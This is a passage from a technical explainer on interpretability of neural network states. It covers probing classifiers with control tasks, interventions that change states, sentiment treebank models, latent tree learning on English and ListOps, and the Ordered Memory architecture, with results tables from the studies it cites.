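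| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points higher on the meaningless one. Its high score on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score.

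*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes that the control score reflects only the probe. Its own probe scored 74% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Part of a control score can come from the state, because a state that clearly identifies the word makes random tags easier to learn. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare probes on the same states.

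Controls can also rule out specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a state from a language model's reasoning into another run will work. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well using only the state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

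Hupkes and colleagues used linear probes to limit how much the probe could compute itself. This offers less protection for a running total, because a linear probe can add. If a GRU stored each number separately with the correct sign, the probe could add them and appear to find a total that the network had never calculated. With only 15 entries, the network seems unlikely to solve the task this way, but the correlation of 0.95 doesn't rule it out.

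### Changing the state

Control tasks can't show whether the network uses what the probe reads, so researchers have to change the state to find out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many equally accurate probes can use different directions in the same state, and accuracy alone doesn't show which of them, if any, the network uses.

Members of the same group soon did this with English. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a recurrent language model that had to choose between verb forms, such as "suggests" and "suggest" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". They trained probes to predict from the model's state whether the verb should be singular or plural. When the model later chose the wrong form, this information was often already faulty at the subject.

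They then paused the model just after the subject, adjusted its state until the probe's prediction moved slightly towards the correct answer, and let it continue. The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

On the 41 ordinary sentences, the model got only three more right, going from 32 to 35. The 369 nonsense sentences, where the number correct rose from 261 to 279, are better evidence. The nudge used the right answer, so it is not a way to make the model better at grammar. But if the model had not used the direction that the probe found, the nudge should have made no difference.

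Deleting the one direction a probe relies on may not remove the information from the network, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network didn't need it, though researchers often assume it does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a state that stores the same quantity twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first entry, deleting that entry disables the probe, but a new probe and the network can both still read y from the second.

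Jiang trained several types of small network, including GRUs, on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. When he deleted the directions a probe used, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. He therefore repeatedly deleted directions and trained new probes, then compared the effect on the network with that of deleting the same number of random directions. For GRUs on the odd-or-even task, deleting 32 of the 128 directions this way removed about 60% of their accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random ones removed none. For tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the figures were 73% and 14%, which is weaker evidence because random deletions also reduced accuracy.

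Most of Jiang's networks used the information the probe found, but networks don't always do so. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's states into separate features and finds many that a probe relies on but that have little effect on the model's output. Deleting features that matter to both the probe and the model changed the model's answers substantially more often than deleting these did.

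The arithmetic study probed its GRU but did not intervene on it. A much more direct test of the cumulative strategy would have been to add 3 to the running total in the middle of an expression and check whether the answer rises by 3.

### Film reviews with a label on every phrase

A program can work out what each node should stand for in arithmetic, but people have to supply this for English. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), Socher, Perelygin and colleagues took 11,855 sentences from film reviews, used an automatic parser to build a tree for each, and paid people online to rate the sentiment of all 215,154 phrases in those trees. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive, and the researchers reduced the ratings to five classes. The raters saw the phrases in random order so that what followed a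 phrase in its sentence would not influence them.

Researchers have since tested many other networks on this collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. One of them, Ordered Memory, finds its own tree.

Socher and colleagues changed the composition function to suit the task. The basic function only adds up weighted entries, but the effect of "not" depends on what follows it, so they also let the network multiply entries of the children. The network adds to each entry of the parent a weighted sum of all products of two child entries. With 25 numbers per vector, this adds 62,500 weights to the basic function's 1,250. They called the result a recursive neural tensor network.

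A single classifier, with the same weights at every node, predicts sentiment from each node's state. The training loss is the sum of its errors over the whole tree, so every phrase helps shape the states.

| Model | Five classes, all phrases | Five classes, whole sentences | Positive or negative, whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor network | 80.7% | 45.7% | 85.4% |
| Basic recursive network | 79.0% | 43.2% | 82.4% |
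| Average of word vectors | 73.3% | 32.7% | 80.1% |
| Word-pair statistics, no tree | 71.0% | 41.9% | 83.1% |

The 80.7% overstates how readable the states are, because most short phrases are neutral and easy to classify. On whole sentences, the tensor network picked the right class less than half the time. A method using simple statistics about pairs of words scored within four points of the tensor network, and was better than the basic recursive network at telling positive sentences from negative ones. A model can evidently do fairly well on film reviews without combining phrases correctly.

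Socher and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the combination matters. They used 131 sentences of the form "X but Y" in which the two parts differ in sentiment, and counted a case as correct only if the model correctly classified the sentiment of X, Y and the phrase joining "but" to Y. The tensor network was correct in 41% of cases, the basic recursive network in 36% and the word-pair model in 27%.

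The negation test used only 21 pairs of sentences, each made up of a positive sentence and its negated version, such as "I liked every single minute of this film" and "I didn't like a single minute of this film". The tensor network correctly reversed its prediction for 15 pairs (71.4%), compared with 7 (33.3%) for the basic network.

A model could pass that test by treating every "not" as negative. Negating a negative sentence is a better check, because "not terrible" should come out less negative than "terrible", though not necessarily positive. The tensor network shifted in the right direction in 81.8% of these cases and the basic one in 45.5%. Socher and colleagues don't give the number of sentences, but all the scores in this test are multiples of one eleventh, so the set was probably tiny. The size of the shift is more persuasive, because the tensor network's positive activation rose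 by 0.35 on average, while the other models' hardly changed.

### What the labels add to the tree

Labels on the nodes specify in advance what each node's state should mean, which a tree alone doesn't do, and training lets a simple classifier read that meaning from the state. The usual worry about probes mostly disappears, because the network and its classifier are trained together. People can also find where a prediction goes wrong. If the network gets "dull" right and "not dull" wrong, the error occurs when it merges "not" with "dull".

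But the labels don't limit what else a state can hold, just as in the concept bottlenecks described earlier. The classifier reduces the state to five scores, while the next merge receives the whole vector, so two phrases with the same predicted sentiment can affect the sentence differently.

Some of that extra information is probably necessary. Dankers and Titov trained a Tree-LSTM on the treebank, giving it the sentiment of each word instead of the word itself. Such a network could hardly learn that "drop dead gorgeous" is praise. When they put the same kinds of bottleneck as before on ordinary Tree-LSTMs, the predictions became, up to a point, more like those of the sentiment-only network.

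They compared the states of networks with and without a bottleneck to see which sentences depended on the lost information. The states were most similar when a phrase had the same sentiment as its parts or a sentiment between theirs. The states differed more when combining the parts reversed the sentiment, and in sentences with sarcasm, irony or idioms. One sentiment per node seems to capture fairly well what plain sentences need to pass up the tree, but it leaves out information that harder sentences use.

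### Supplied trees in recent work

Getting three ratings for each of 215,154 phrases takes about 645,000 judgements, so newer work looks for labels that need no raters. *Detecting Speculative Language in Biomedical Texts using Recurrent Neural Tensor Networks* (Dixit, 2026) reuses the tensor network to find statements that biomedical researchers hedge, such as "the promoter is probably effective". The dataset marks the words that make each sentence speculative. Dixit labels a node speculative if it contains the whole marked phrase, and not speculative otherwise.

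The network reached an F1 score of 0.885 on whole sentences, barely above the 0.881 of a linear classifier that only checks which pairs of words occur. The labels also carry less information than people's ratings do. Once a node contains the marked phrase, every node above it does too, so the network mostly has to pass a positive label up the tree. Some words, such as "or", are speculative only in certain contexts. A strictly recursive network builds the state for a single word without using its context, so it can't always label such words correctly.

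*Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* takes its training labels from the parser and the text. Each node has a grammatical state of 64 numbers and a meaning state of 1,024. The network is trained to predict the type of phrase, the type of its neighbour in the tree, and which of the two comes first from the grammatical states. It is also trained to write out the phrase and its neighbour word for word, and to predict their order, from the meaning states.

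The researchers tested the finished sentence vectors with probes for properties such as sentence length, tense and whether the subject is plural. Starting from the word vectors of RoBERTa, a language model, the network averaged 81.9% over seven properties, compared with 75.9% for a plain average of the same word vectors. The probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, so Hewitt and Liang's warning about flexible probes also applies to these results.

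Most of the benefit came from the task of writing out the phrase. Removing that task lowered the average score by about nine points, while removing any other single task lowered it by one point at most. This network learns to keep the words of a phrase recoverable from its state. The arithmetic states were readable for nearly the opposite reason, because the two-number network had to replace (5 + 3) with an 8. Keeping the words recoverable suits a general-purpose sentence vector, but it doesn't give people a short description of what each node contributes.

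The network also inherits the parser's mistakes. It did poorly on two further tests in which half the sentences were scrambled or otherwise odd, and the researchers attributed this to bad parse trees. They suggest that a future version could learn the tree together with the sentence vectors.

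## Two early networks that choose their own trees

Two of the networks introduced earlier choose their own trees by hard decisions, one using reinforcement learning and the other the straight-through method with Gumbel noise. Both were more accurate on English than similar networks that used a parser's trees. Later experiments found no useful grammar in the trees they chose, although their accuracy had raised hopes of one. Their node states therefore cannot be assumed to belong to phrases that a person could recognise. The experiments also showed that neither network could learn the correct trees for ListOps, although the task requires them.

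### How each network builds its tree

Later papers call Yogatama and colleagues' network RL-SPINN, because it is SPINN with a parser trained by reinforcement learning. A small network computes the probabilities of SHIFT and REDUCE from the top two states on the stack and the next unread word. To keep the tree valid, the program can't reduce with fewer than two items on the stack or shift when no words are left.

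The small network can very easily learn a poor solution, because a single large weight in favour of REDUCE makes it choose REDUCE whenever the rules allow. It then always merges from left to right, whatever the words are.

The Gumbel Tree-LSTM of Choi and colleagues compares all adjacent pairs instead of using a stack. For the words "the cat sat on", it computes candidate states for "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat on". It scores each candidate by multiplying the entries of its state by those of a learned "query vector" and adding up the products. If the scores give probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the network merges "sat on" 40% of the time during training. After training, it always merges the most probable pair, "the cat".

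The network computes the score from the candidate's own state, so that state has to hold both the information about the phrase that later merges use and some indication of how good the merge is compared with the alternatives. In the running ListOps example, the state for [MIN 4 7] would need to hold a 4 and also something that gives it a higher score than competing merges. A person who read the state as only a 4 would miss part of what the network uses.

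The Gumbel Tree-LSTM trains much faster than RL-SPINN. The version with states of 100 numbers took about 0.6 hours to train on a standard set of English sentence pairs, while RL-SPINN took three to four days. RL-SPINN had to process one example at a time because every sampled tree required a different computation.

### A replication on pairs of sentences

Those sentence pairs come from natural language inference, a task in which the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is playing music". The network computes one vector for each sentence, and a classifier compares the two vectors.

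RL-SPINN scored 80.5% on this task, compared with 78.5% for the same kind of network using a parser's trees. Yogatama and colleagues found some sensible phrases in its trees, such as "a boy" and "wearing sunglasses", but also "playing frisbee in" and "outside a". The Gumbel Tree-LSTM scored higher, at 82.6%, but Choi and colleagues did not compare its trees with reference trees.

Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, rebuilt both networks in shared code to compare them fairly. They trained the networks on just under a million sentence pairs and tested them on MultiNLI, whose sentences are longer and more varied than those in the original collection. They trained each network five times, with different random starting weights and settings.

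For comparison, they trained a version of SPINN that merges exactly as the Gumbel Tree-LSTM does but learns its trees from the Stanford Parser, an automatic parser for English. They also tried a Tree-LSTM with random trees and with balanced trees that split every group of words as evenly as possible. In the table, accuracy is for the best run, and the other figures are averages. Agreement is the parse F1 between the trees from different runs, and depth is the average number of merges between a word and the root.

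| Network or trees | Accuracy | Agreement between runs | F1 with Stanford Parser | F1 with left-branching trees | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN, trained to parse | 68.1% | 73.2 | 70.5 | 19.2 | 6.1 |
| Gumbel Tree-LSTM | 69.5% | 49.9 | 23.7 | 32.6 | 4.1 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3% | 92.7 | 18.8 | 95.0 | 8.6 |
| Random trees | 68.0% | 32.6 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 4.4 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2% | 100.0 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 3.9 |

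RL-SPINN had learned the easy solution of making nearly all of its trees left-branching. Its runs agreed only for this reason, so high agreement between runs does not show that a model has learned a meaningful grammar. An ordinary LSTM, a recurrent network that also works from left to right, scored higher, at 69.1%.

Of the two, only the Gumbel Tree-LSTM beat the parser-trained network, but its trees were less like the Stanford Parser's than random trees were. Williams and colleagues found a few patterns in its trees. In 77% of sentences, the network merged the first two words, which makes sense for "the man" but also produces "Kings frequently". It usually merged "not" with the next word, which is reasonable in many sentences but gives "not at" in "not at all". It also built the phrases "we briefly" and "discussed the".

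The network's trees were nearly as shallow as balanced ones. It gave almost no probability to merges that would make the tree unnecessarily deep and spread the rest fairly evenly over the others. It seems to have learned a preference for shallow trees more than a grammar.

This makes the node states difficult to interpret, even though the decisions are discrete and the tree is visible. To test whether a state holds the meaning of its phrase, a person needs some idea of that meaning, and "discussed the" has no obvious meaning.

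The choice of tree also had little effect on accuracy. Random trees did almost as well as the Stanford Parser's trees, which scored 68.2% in the same Tree-LSTM. One likely reason is that all these networks first ran a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions. Each word's vector could therefore already contain information about the words around it, so information could get from one phrase to another without passing through the tree.

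Williams and colleagues also trained versions without this component, so information had to go through the tree. On the harder sentences, models given the parser's trees then scored 67.6% and those given random trees 66.2%, so sensible trees helped a little more than they had with the component. The Gumbel Tree-LSTM lost its advantage on these sentences, scoring 67.5%, slightly below the 67.8% of the parser-trained SPINN. But the Gumbel Tree-LSTM kept its lead on the original collection of simpler sentences, so the extra component doesn't explain all of its success.

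### Trees that ignore the words

Perhaps English tasks of this kind don't reward a network for finding phrases. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, tested this on ten tasks, including classifying news, translating English into Chinese, and rebuilding a sentence from its vector. They gave the same Tree-LSTM different trees and averaged five runs for each. The table shows four of the tasks, for networks in which each word's vector holds information about only that word. The two left columns give accuracy, and the others give BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the output's wording matches a reference.

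| Trees | Relation between two words | Inference | Translation | Rebuilding the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic parser | 66.6 | 81.3 | 19.1 | 44.3 |
| Gumbel Tree-LSTM | 66.7 | 80.4 | 17.4 | 39.5 |
| Balanced | 66.2 | 81.1 | 19.0 | 49.4 |
| Left-branching | 67.8 | 81.3 | 19.2 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching | 68.6 | 81.0 | 19.7 | 54.7 |

The parser's trees did not beat the best of the three trivial kinds by more than 0.3 points on any of the ten tasks. Taking the best of three favours the trivial trees somewhat, but they contain no information about grammar.

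Shi and colleagues explain the results by how far each word is from the root. In a balanced tree over 32 words, every word is five merges from the root, while in a left-branching tree the first word is 31 merges away. Each merge can lose some information about the word. To test this explanation, they generated random trees and varied how often they split a group of words evenly instead of separating off its last word. Shallower trees generally gave better results on the three tasks they tried.

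Right-branching trees are as deep as left-branching ones, but they put the first words of the sentence closest to the root. This helps when the network generates a sentence from left to right, because a mistake in the first few words tends to cause mistakes in the rest.

Training on such tasks therefore tends to favor trees with short paths, which fits the shallow trees of the Gumbel Tree-LSTM. Shi and colleagues suggest that networks may pick up some grammar without an explicit tree, and they don't conclude that grammar is useless for understanding language. If networks do learn grammar this way, a trivial tree could work well because its node states contain grammatical information that the tree doesn't show. The tree would then be a poor guide to what the network computes.

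### Better gradients, similar trees

The training methods could also be the cause. Reinforcement learning gives noisy feedback, and the Gumbel method commits to one merge at a time. *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers* (Maillard and Clark, 2018) tested two networks that compare more alternatives during training.

One of the two networks blends every way of splitting every stretch of a sentence. Maillard and Clark noticed that even at a low temperature, it sometimes gave substantial weight to more than one split, so its answer drew on several trees at once, which is the leakage through soft decisions described earlier. When they replaced the blend with a hard choice and a straight-through gradient, accuracy hardly changed, so the network evidently didn't depend much on the extra trees.

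Their other network builds trees with SHIFT and REDUCE, using beam search to keep several promising sequences of moves instead of one. It starts training with 50 sequences and soon narrows them to five. The answer comes from the best sequence, but the gradient also reaches the others, so the network needs no reinforcement learning.

Both networks had states of 100 numbers and scored about 69% on MultiNLI, close to the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, whose states had 300. But their trees resembled English grammar no more than random trees did. Parse F1 against the Stanford Parser's trees was 23.7 for the network that considers every split, 23.5 for the one with beam search, and 27.0 for random trees.

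The two networks' trees partly agreed, with an F1 of 42.6 on MultiNLI, compared with about 46 between two runs of the same network. On the original collection, which has shorter sentences, these figures rose to 55 and about 60. So the data and the task seem to shape the trees more than the choice between these two parsers does.

### ListOps separates two explanations

Tests on English can't show whether these networks fail to find sensible trees because they don't need them or because they can't learn them. Nangia and Bowman built ListOps to tell these explanations apart, because the task is easy for a network that has the correct tree and hard for one that doesn't.

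A Tree-LSTM with states of 128 numbers reached 98.7% when given the correct trees. Over four runs each, an LSTM of the same size averaged 71.5%, RL-SPINN 60.7% and the Gumbel Tree-LSTM 57.6%. Making the LSTM eight times wider raised its best score by only about one point, to 74.4%.

The correct tree was worth more than 27 points here, so the task strongly rewarded finding it. A Tree-LSTM could do the arithmetic when it had the right tree, so the composition function wasn't the obstacle. A simple lack of data wasn't the obstacle either. When Nangia and Bowman increased the training set from 90,000 to 990,000 examples, the two networks improved but stayed well behind the LSTM.

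The two networks' trees differed almost as much from run to run as random trees do. RL-SPINN's F1 against the correct trees ranged from 18.5 to 71.1 and averaged 39.8, which is below the 41.6 that left-branching trees score without any learning. The Gumbel Tree-LSTM averaged 44.5.

The two networks did worse than the LSTM, which is odd because they could have merged everything from left to right and worked in much the same way. Nangia and Bowman suggest that this happened because the networks kept changing their trees during training. A composition function has to start over when its trees keep changing, whereas the LSTM can steadily improve because it always reads in the same order.

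These results show that the two networks, trained as they were, couldn't learn trees they clearly needed. They don't show that this inability caused the strange trees on English, where both explanations could be true. Training's failure to find a good solution also doesn't prove that the network has none. Nangia and Bowman wrote that the models "may be incapable of learning to parse", but within a year a similar network had learned to parse.

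### Training the parser at the right pace

Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019) introduced that network in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*. They attribute the earlier failures largely to the two parts of the network learning at different speeds. The composition function learns quickly because it gets a precise gradient for whatever tree the parser picked, while the parser learns slowly because its feedback is noisy. By the time the parser starts to improve, the composition function has adapted to the bad trees from early in training.

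A made-up example shows how the parser can get stuck this way. Suppose that nine times out of ten it wrongly merges the digits in "[MIN 4 7" with each other before merging in the operation. The composition function is then trained nine times as often on the wrong merge as on the correct one. It might produce the right answer 40% of the time after the wrong merge and only 15% after the correct one, even if it could reach 100% after the correct merge with enough training. The reward then reinforces the wrong merge, so the parser keeps making it.

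Havrylov and colleagues combined the Gumbel Tree-LSTM's way of merging pairs with reinforcement learning, and made several changes:

- **Separate weights.** The parser has its own Tree-LSTM for scoring merges, so that the composition function's stronger gradient doesn't drown out the parser's. When the two shared weights, accuracy was 64.7%.
- **A fairer comparison.** The training method judges a sampled tree against the tree that the parser currently considers best for the same expression, instead of against the average of recent rewards.
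- **Several updates per sample.** The parser learns from each batch of sampled trees up to 15 times, using a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each tree's probability can move.
- **A bonus for variety.** The parser gets a small reward for spreading its probability over many trees, so that it doesn't settle on one strategy too early.

The fairer comparison matters because long expressions are harder. Suppose the reward is minus the error and has recently averaged −1. On a long expression, the parser's preferred tree gets −2 and a sampled tree gets −1.5. Comparing the sampled tree with the average would make the parser less likely to choose it again, even though it did better than the preferred tree. Comparing the two trees directly makes the parser more likely to choose the sampled one.

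PPO limits how far the ratio of a tree's new probability to its old one can move the parser's training. If the limit is a 20% change, a successful tree with a probability of 10% can rise to 12%, after which the same sample no longer pushes it higher. The parser can therefore learn more from each sample, and keep up with the composition function, without shifting too far towards a tree that happened to do well once.

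The average accuracies on ListOps show that the changes had to work together:

| What the reward is compared with | Without PPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Average of recent rewards | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| The parser's preferred tree | 64.0% | 99.2% |

All five runs with both changes scored at least 98.2%. One run that used PPO with the average of recent rewards reached 96.0%, so that combination can work but rarely does.

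Havrylov and colleagues infer from the network's accuracy that the parser found the correct trees. Accuracy is often weak evidence for this, as earlier sections explained, but it is stronger here because the network trained on expressions of up to 130 tokens and lost little accuracy on expressions of up to 1,000. It's hard to see how it could do that without respecting the brackets.

### What the separate parts store

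Splitting the network in two also made its states easier to interpret. The parser and the composition function each compute a vector for the whole expression. The parser's vectors pointed in almost the same direction for all valid expressions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

To check whether the parser's vectors contained anything of interest, Havrylov and colleagues removed an operation or a closing bracket from each test expression. The vectors for the broken expressions differed widely, except where the result was an unfinished expression of a kind the parser had already seen. Comparing a vector with that of one randomly chosen valid expression distinguished valid from broken expressions 99.99% of the time.

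The parser's vector therefore shows whether an expression is well formed but does not seem to encode the expression's value. So the parser is unlikely to work out the answer and pass it on through the shape of the tree, the far-fetched case described earlier. Very small differences between vectors could still carry some information about the digits.

The composition function's vectors contained less information about grammar, but still some: a simple classifier using them told valid from broken expressions 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Gumbel Tree-LSTM uses the same state to choose the tree and to compute the value, so separating these two jobs should make values easier to read from the composition function's states. Havrylov and colleagues tested those states for grammar but not for values, and they didn't swap states between expressions to see whether the answer changed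 as expected.

### A fragile success

Whether the network finds the solution depends on details of training. Havrylov and colleagues used Adadelta, a method for setting the size of each weight update. When they replaced it with Adam, another common method, average accuracy fell to 73.0%. The best run still reached 99.0%, so the network could represent the solution, but most runs with Adam didn't find it.

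*NeurIPS 2019 Reproducibility Challenge Ordered Memory Baselines* (Borisov, D'Iorio and Hyacinthe, 2023), a student project at McGill University, retrained the network on only 20,000 of the 90,000 examples because of limited computing resources. The network scored 56.9% with PPO and 53.8% without it, and its best score across different batch sizes was 58.8%. With Adam, it scored only 15%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. RL-SPINN scored 45.6%.

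On the full training set, Borisov and colleagues ran the network only without PPO and got 60.1%, roughly in line with the 64.0% in the original study. This confirmed the failure without PPO, but they didn't test the 99.2% reported with it. Their results with less data don't contradict that figure, but they suggest that the method needs many examples. Even Ordered Memory, a later network that reached 99.9% on the full set, scored only 61% with 20,000 examples.

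The original networks still scored poorly with Nangia and Bowman's larger training sets, and a better training method wasn't enough when data were short. A low score on ListOps can therefore come from the training method, the amount of data or the settings, so it doesn't by itself show what a network can represent.

### The repaired network on English

Havrylov and colleagues' network also made it possible to return to English text with a training method that could find trees when a task required them. The network scored 84.3% on the original inference task with states of 100 numbers, and 70.7% on MultiNLI with states of 300. Both scores were slightly higher than the Gumbel Tree-LSTM's. On film reviews, the two networks performed about equally well.

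But its trees were no more meaningful. On natural language inference and film reviews, the parser spread its probability over many trees and mostly produced nearly balanced ones. Two of the four networks trained on MultiNLI produced left-branching trees.

The settings for MultiNLI help to explain this. Havrylov and colleagues chose them by accuracy, and the best ones used a single parser update per sample and no bonus for variety. Tuning for accuracy on English therefore removed two of the changes that the network had relied on for ListOps. This supports the view that the inference task does little to push a network towards grammatical phrases, but it isn't conclusive, because the full method might have found better trees without improving accuracy.

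Another option is to change the task. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* trains a network to compress and rebuild text, without labels. The network still makes hard merges with the straight-through Gumbel method, but it considers all possible trees instead of greedily choosing the best pair.

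## Ordered Memory: a differentiable stack that recovers the tree

Havrylov and colleagues' network needed careful training because it makes hard decisions about what to merge, which give its parser noisy feedback. *Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of the same name that makes only soft decisions, so ordinary gradients can train the whole network at once. It answered 99.97% of ListOps expressions correctly, and its trees had a parse F1 of 100.

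Ordered Memory is designed to keep most of its memory free of the blending that usually makes soft states hard to read. Its trees are readable on artificial tasks, but Shen and colleagues did not test whether its states are readable too.

### How earlier soft stacks blur

An ordinary stack either removes its top item or keeps it. Hard choices like this have zero gradient, which is a problem for training. In 2015, two groups built stacks that can partially remove an item.

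*Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (Joulin and Mikolov, 2015) shifts the contents of the whole stack at every push or pop. Suppose the stack holds 2, 8 and 5, from the top down, and the network gives half its weight to popping and half to doing nothing. Popping would leave 8, 5 and an empty place, and doing nothing would leave 2, 8 and 5. If the empty place counts as 0, the average is 5, 6.5 and 2.5. Every number in the stack has changed, although the only uncertainty was whether to remove the top item.

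*Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette et al., 2015) leaves the stored vectors unchanged and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. Half a pop lowers the strength of the top item from 1 to 0.5. The network then reads from the top down until the strengths add up to 1, a rule that *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* (2018) sets out in detail. In the same example, it reads half of the 2 and half of the 8, which makes 5. A full pop then removes the rest of the 2 and half of the 8, so the next reading is 6.5, made from half of the 8 and half of the 5 below it. Each further full pop also leaves the network halfway between two items, so it keeps reading mixtures as it works down the stack.

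Shen and colleagues add that such stacks can usually push or pop only once per token, but a token may need several merges or none. *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (2025) still uses the stack with strengths, but mentions a variant in which the pop strength can exceed 1, so one step can remove several items.

### Slots, candidates and a pointer

Ordered Memory has a fixed number of slots, each holding one vector. The slots form a stack, with slot 1 at the top and the last slot at the bottom. Each occupied slot represents one subtree, and together these subtrees cover all the tokens before the current one.

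A second set of slots, the candidate memory, holds the subtrees that could come next, all of which end with the current token. The smallest is the token alone, the next is the token merged with the subtree just before it, and the largest covers the whole input so far.

When a new token arrives, a small network compares it with the candidate in each slot and gives the slot a score, which softmax turns into a weight. The weights point to the slot that should now be the top of the stack. The candidate in that slot moves into the memory, and deeper slots stay unchanged. The network then places the new token just above that slot and merges downward, one slot at a time, to make the next set of candidates.

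Shen and colleagues illustrate this with five items, a to e, of which a and b belong together. Suppose the full tree is ((a b) ((c d) e)), the memory has three slots, and the pointer is perfectly sharp:

| New item | Pointer | Memory | New candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | slot 3 | empty | slot 3: a |
| b | slot 3 | slot 3: a | slot 2: b; slot 3: ab |
| c | slot 3 | slot 3: ab | slot 2: c; slot 3: (ab)c |
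| d | slot 2 | slot 2: c; slot 3: ab | slot 1: d; slot 2: cd; slot 3: (ab)(cd) |
| e | slot 2 | slot 2: cd; slot 3: ab | slot 1: e; slot 2: (cd)e; slot 3: (ab)((cd)e) |

The last candidate in slot 3 covers the whole input and serves as the network's output. The network determines where each item belongs only after reading the next one. When c arrives, the network makes one candidate for c alone and another that combines ab with c. When d arrives, it selects c alone and discards the other candidate.

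The actual network replaces these clean choices with sums of pointer weights. For a given slot, let w be the total weight on that slot and all deeper ones, and let u be the total weight on that slot and all shallower ones. Then:

memory = w · (old candidate) + (1 − w) · (old memory)

candidate = u · merge(memory in this slot, candidate in the slot above) + (1 − u) · (new token)

If all the weight is on slot 2 of three, w is 1, 1 and 0 from the top down, so slots 1 and 2 take the old candidates and slot 3 keeps its contents. The values of u are 0, 1 and 1, which mark only slots 2 and 3 as occupied, so the network ignores the candidate copied into slot 1. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022), Shen's thesis, uses the same pattern, (0, 1, 1), to explain how the network avoids pointing at empty parts of the stack. The rule that overwriting a slot also overwrites everything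 above it comes from Ordered Neurons, an earlier design by some of the same researchers.

The merge uses a composition function that Shen and colleagues call the gated recursive cell:

parent = normalize(g₁ · left + g₂ · right + g₃ · new)

A two-layer network computes the new material and the three gates from the children, and the normalization gives the result a standard mean and spread. As in a Tree-LSTM, the gates let a merge keep a child almost unchanged. For example, when a network has read "[MAX 3" and the next digit is 2, the largest digit is still 3, so the state hardly needs to change. Unlike in a Tree-LSTM, each node has only one vector.

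As in the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, each state vector has to both hold a value and help place the next token, because the pointer's scores depend on the candidates' vectors.

### When the pointer is unsure

Suppose the memory has four slots and the pointer puts half its weight on slot 1 and half on slot 2. The values of w are then 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Slot 2 becomes an even mixture of its old contents and the candidate, but slots 3 and 4 are unchanged. In Joulin and Mikolov's stack, the same amount of uncertainty would have changed all four slots. Shen and colleagues consider preserving the older contents the crucial difference from earlier soft stacks, and suggest that it may make the network easier to train.

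They also write that the copying is complete at or before the last slot, which is slightly too strong. Softmax never gives exactly zero, and the pointer is always allowed to choose the last slot, so a little of each candidate gets into every slot at every step. If the last slot received a weight of 0.1% at each step, about 37% of its original contents would remain after 1,000 steps. The uncertainty can also spread through the candidates, because the network computes each one from the candidate above it. If the pointer later selects a deep slot, a mixture made near the top ends up in that slot.

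### Reading off the tree

To extract a tree, Shen and colleagues use only the slot with the largest weight at each step. The number of merges is that slot's number minus the previous token's slot number. In the example, c is in slot 2 and the largest weight is on slot 2 when d arrives, so nothing is merged yet. When e arrives, d is in slot 1 and the largest weight is on slot 2, so there is one merge, of c with d. After the last token, the procedure merges whatever is left, starting at the top of the stack.

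This gives a definite tree even if the pointer's weights were nearly equal. Suppose that when d arrives, the pointer puts 0.55 on slot 2 and 0.45 on slot 3. The extracted tree then keeps c separate from ab, as it would with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. But slot 3 of the memory holds 0.55 of the vector for ab and 0.45 of the vector for (ab)c, which comes from a tree that the person never sees.

Shen and colleagues say the procedure recovers the computation approximately. A parse F1 of 100 means only that the highest-weighted choice was correct at every step, and they don't report how concentrated the weights were on those choices.

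### Logical formulas

The first test uses an artificial task described in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures* (Bowman, Manning and Potts, 2015). The network reads two formulas built from six variables and the words "and", "or" and "not", and picks which of seven logical relations holds between them. For example, "p" implies "p or q", and "p" contradicts "not p". Brackets alone determine how the parts of a formula combine, so the network has to use them.

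As in ListOps, each node has a clear intended meaning, which here is the set of truth assignments that make its formula true. Six variables allow 64 assignments, so describing this set completely takes up to 64 bits, compared with 3.3 for a digit.

Shen and colleagues trained on formulas with up to six operations and tested on formulas with seven to twelve. In a separate test, they removed every training example in which "not" directly followed "and" or "or", then tested on examples that contained this pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent:

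| Network | 7 operations | 9 operations | 12 operations | Unseen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88 | 80 | 69 | 59 |
| Ordered Memory | 98 | 96 | 92 | 81 |
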